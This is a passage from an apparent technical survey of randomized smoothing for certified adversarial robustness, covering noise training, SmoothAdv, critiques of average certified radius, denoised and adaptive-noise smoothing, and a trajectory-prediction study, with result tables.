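| 0.12 | 83% | 68% | 93% | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| 0.25 | 77% | 55% | 89% | 0.56 | 0.42 |
| 0.50 | 66% | 42% | 82% | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 1.00 | 47% | 21% | 73% | 1.07 | 0.50 |

The gap in clean accuracy between the best and worst class is 18 points in a network without noise, and it grows from 26 points at $\sigma=0.12$ to 52 at $\sigma=1.0$. Cats have the lowest accuracy at both noise levels, with 67% and 22% in one set of results. *Intriguing Properties of Input-dependent Randomized Smoothing* (2021) calls this a serious fairness problem and gives it as a reason to prefer small noise levels.

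Noise training doesn't necessarily help, because the classifier that is best on noisy inputs may be bad on clean ones. Mohapatra and colleagues give a one-dimensional example in which one class sits at zero. Most of the other class sits slightly to the left, but a few outliers are far enough to the right to pull its average above zero. When the noise is large, the best classifier on noisy data assigns points on the left to the class at zero, so it misclassifies almost all of the other class.

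### When noise training helps the vote

Noise training followed by a vote applies noise twice, and each application can shrink a region. In *Understanding Noise-Augmented Training for Randomized Smoothing*, Pal and Sulam (2023) found that in problems with two classes, whether the extra application is worthwhile depends on their "interference distance", roughly the average distance between separate regions of the same class.

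If the regions are far apart, noise training only does harm. Suppose inputs are spread evenly along a line and class A occupies an isolated interval of width 1. A vote at $\sigma=0.5$ narrows the interval to 0.93. If the model is also trained with the same noise before the vote, the interval narrows to 0.84.

If the regions are close together, noise training can merge them into one that is large enough to survive the vote. For example, if class A occupies two intervals of width 1 with a gap of 0.4 between them, a vote with $\sigma=1.5$ eliminates class A when the model is trained without noise. Training at $\sigma=0.5$ fills the gap and produces a single interval about 2.3 wide, of which the vote preserves 1.6. The smoothed classifier then misclassifies the gap but classifies 62% of class A correctly.

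These theorems assume that training finds the best possible classifier for its training distribution, and that this classifier also gives sensible predictions at the noisy points used in the vote. These assumptions rule out the problem Cohen and colleagues described, that an ordinary network has not learned to classify noisy images. So the case where noise training hurts is not a reason to skip it for photographs, and Pal and Sulam's experiments suggest that noise training helps on real image data.

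Pal and Sulam's more practical finding is that the noise level in training need not match the level in the vote. Allowing the two to differ improved the results on MNIST and CIFAR-10. By contrast, when Cohen and colleagues held the vote at $\sigma=0.5$ and varied the training noise, certified accuracy was highest when the levels matched, and too little training noise lowered it more than too much did. But Pal and Sulam's theory concerns errors on clean inputs, and the best training noise for clean accuracy may not be the best for certified accuracy.

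### Adding adversarial training

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) combined smoothing with adversarial training. Its method, SmoothAdv, searches for a perturbation that makes the overall vote wrong. To find one, it averages the base network's class probabilities over several noisy copies of the image and takes gradient steps that lower the average probability of the correct class. The network then trains on noisy copies of the perturbed image.

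An earlier attack averaged the *loss* over the noisy copies and worked poorly, because a few copies on which the network is confidently wrong can dominate the average cross-entropy while hardly affecting the vote. Ordinary adversarial training of the base network didn't work well either, because it makes the network resist attacks on single images, but the certificate depends on how the network handles noise.

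SmoothAdv raised the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 43% to 58% at a radius of 0.5, and from 7% to 18% at a radius of 2.0. On ImageNet, it raised the best certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 from 49% to 56%. These figures compare the best classifiers at each radius, which may use different noise levels, so they don't show how clean accuracy changed.

*Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compares plain noise training with SmoothAdv and several later methods at the same noise level on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Plain noise training had higher clean accuracy, and the other methods overtook it only at larger radii.

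This is the closest that classifier experiments come to testing Deng and colleagues' theorem about noise and sensitivity. It shows that adversarial training still lowers clean accuracy when noise is present, but not whether the drop is smaller than it would be without noise, as it should be under the theorem. Checking that would take a matching pair of networks trained without noise against the same attack. The attackers also differ, because the one in the theorem sees the noise before choosing a perturbation, while SmoothAdv has to choose one perturbation for all the noisy copies.

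A linear classifier avoids both difficulties. The earlier example had two Gaussian classes and two features, with means 1 and 0.5 and variances 1 and 0.1. Noise training at level $\sigma$ gives the weights $(\Sigma+\sigma^2I)^{-1}\mu$, which have the same form as Kumano's best robust classifier, and the vote does not change the resulting classifier's predictions. At $\sigma=0.65$, noise training produces the same classifier as adversarial training at a radius of 0.5, and the clean error rises from 3.1% to 6.1%.

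Without noise, adversarial training at a radius of 0.1 raises the clean error by 0.05 percentage points. With noise at $\sigma=0.65$, it raises the error on noisy inputs by only 0.03 points, as we would expect from the theorem, but it raises the error on clean inputs by 0.49 points, for the same reason as in regression. The larger figure matters because the smoothed classifier makes the same predictions on clean inputs as the base classifier.

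### A metric that rewards giving up

Many papers since 2020 have judged smoothed classifiers by their average certified radius, counting misclassified images as zero. Sun and colleagues argue that this average can rise while a classifier gets worse on difficult images.

Certified radius grows unevenly with $p_A$. At $\sigma=1$, an image whose correct class gets 99% of the vote has a radius of 2.3, and raising that share to 99.9% adds about 0.8. Raising the correct class's share from 10% to 49% on a difficult image adds nothing, because the image is still misclassified.

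In an extreme case, a classifier that always gives the same answer can look more robust than one that is right on every image. With two equally common classes, the constant classifier has a clean accuracy of 50%, against 100% for the other. If the accurate classifier wins 90% of the vote on each image, its average radius is 1.28 with unlimited noisy copies. The constant classifier always wins 100% of the vote, so its radius on the half of the images it gets right is limited only by the number of copies. With 100,000 copies, its average radius over all images is 1.9. With small numbers of copies, the ranking can change more than once, with the constant classifier ahead at 50 copies, behind at 100 and ahead again at 200.

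Real training methods show a milder form of the same problem. On CIFAR-10 at $\sigma=0.5$, plain noise training had an average radius of 0.56, SmoothAdv 0.68 and the best later method 0.76. All the newer methods did worse than plain noise training on images with a low $p_A$. To show how much neglecting difficult images can raise the average radius, Sun and colleagues modified plain noise training to discard them and concentrate on easy ones. This gave the highest average radius then reported on CIFAR-10.

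Averaging only over correctly classified images is even worse. In the table of class accuracies, that average triples between $\sigma=0.12$ and $\sigma=1.0$ while clean accuracy falls from 83% to 47%. At $\sigma=3.0$ it reaches 1.80, although accuracy on the worst class is 1%. Sun and colleagues recommend reporting the whole distribution of $p_A$ across the test set, where $p_A$ is taken for the correct label. Clean accuracy is the share of images with $p_A$ above one half, and certified accuracy at a given radius is the share above the higher value that matches that radius.

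### Removing the noise before classifying

Denoised smoothing makes classification easier by passing each noisy copy through a denoising network before giving it to an ordinary classifier. The vote and the certificate work the same way as before, because the denoiser and classifier together count as the base classifier. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues used diffusion models as denoisers. These models learn to generate images from noise step by step, but a single step is enough for denoising here.

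Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, report results for this method with existing networks and no further training:

| Dataset and noise level | Clean accuracy, noise training (2019) | Clean accuracy, denoising |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, $\sigma=0.5$ | 57% | 74.4% |
| ImageNet, $\sigma=1.0$ | 44% | 56.0% |
| CIFAR-10, $\sigma=0.25$ | 77% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-10, $\sigma=0.5$ | 66% | 73.5% |
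| CIFAR-10, $\sigma=1.0$ | 47% | 48.0% |

Certified accuracy also improved. On ImageNet at $\sigma=0.5$, it rose from 46% to 64.4% at a radius of 0.5 and from 37% to 52.4% at a radius of 1.0.

Part of the gain comes from better classifiers. The ImageNet system combines a 305-million-parameter classifier with a 552-million-parameter denoiser, both much larger than the 2019 network. This part of the gain would appear even without noise, so it does not reduce the drop caused by smoothing. In the last row of the table, at $\sigma=1.0$, even a far better system gains only one point because the noise destroys so much of a small CIFAR-10 image.

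### Choosing the noise for each image

Randomised smoothing uses one noise level for every image, though some images stay recognisable under heavy noise and others don't. If the level were higher for images that tolerate more noise, an attacker could change the level by changing the image, and the certificate is derived for a constant level. An approach based on the original proof allows the level to vary only very slowly from one input to the next.

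Sun and colleagues avoid this problem by proving that the noise level only has to be constant within the certified radius. Their system, Dual Randomized Smoothing, first uses one smoothed network to choose a noise level from a short list. That network's certificate gives a radius within which the choice can't change. A second smoothed network then labels the image at the chosen level, and the final certified radius is the smaller of the two networks' radii. Certifying an image takes about 60% longer than with a fixed level.

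How good the results look depends on the comparison. In these ImageNet figures, the adaptive methods choose between $\sigma=0.5$ and $\sigma=1.0$. Multiscale is an earlier adaptive method.

| Method | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1.0 | Certified at 1.5 | Certified at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, $\sigma=0.5$ | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Fixed, $\sigma=1.0$ | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
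| Multiscale | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

Dual beats Multiscale at radii from 0.5 to 1.5, but a fixed level of 0.5 beats Dual at every radius except 2.0, where the fixed level can certify nothing. On CIFAR-10, Dual's clean accuracy is 70.5%, compared with 76.5% for Multiscale and 73.5% for denoising at a fixed $\sigma=0.5$. Adaptive noise therefore lets one system certify a wider range of radii, with little loss of accuracy compared with using $\sigma=1.0$ throughout, but it does not raise clean accuracy above what a well-chosen fixed level gives.

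### Predicting where vehicles will go

Smoothing occasionally improves clean accuracy. Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, applied it to two models that forecast a vehicle's path from its recent movements. Because this is regression, the smoothed model averages its forecasts over 20 noisy copies of the input instead of taking a vote. They added noise either to the recorded positions or to the vehicle's control inputs, such as acceleration. Adding it to the control inputs keeps the noisy path physically plausible.

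The clearest improvement was for a model called ADAPT on recordings of German roundabouts, where a small amount of control noise reduced its average error without an attack from 0.537 to 0.494 metres. The error rose in the other eleven settings. For the other model, Trajectron++, the error on the same roundabouts rose from 0.116 metres to at least 0.300. On a second dataset, from a driving simulator, the best settings left both models' errors almost unchanged.

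Smoothing helped much more under attack. With an attack that could shift the recorded path by up to 0.25 metres, Trajectron++ had an average error of 4.99 metres on the roundabouts. Smoothing with control noise in both training and use cut this to 0.49 metres.

Schumann and colleagues suggest that smoothing can act as regularisation that protects against overfitting, and they cite Bishop's result on training with noise. That result doesn't quite fit, because ADAPT improved when noise was present only at prediction time. Its error rose to 0.647 metres when the same noise was also present in training. A closer explanation is that an overfitted model's forecasts change too sharply with small changes in the input, and averaging over nearby inputs reduces this sensitivity. Averaging also flattens real curves, which may be why Trajectron++, which had a much smaller error to begin with, got worse.
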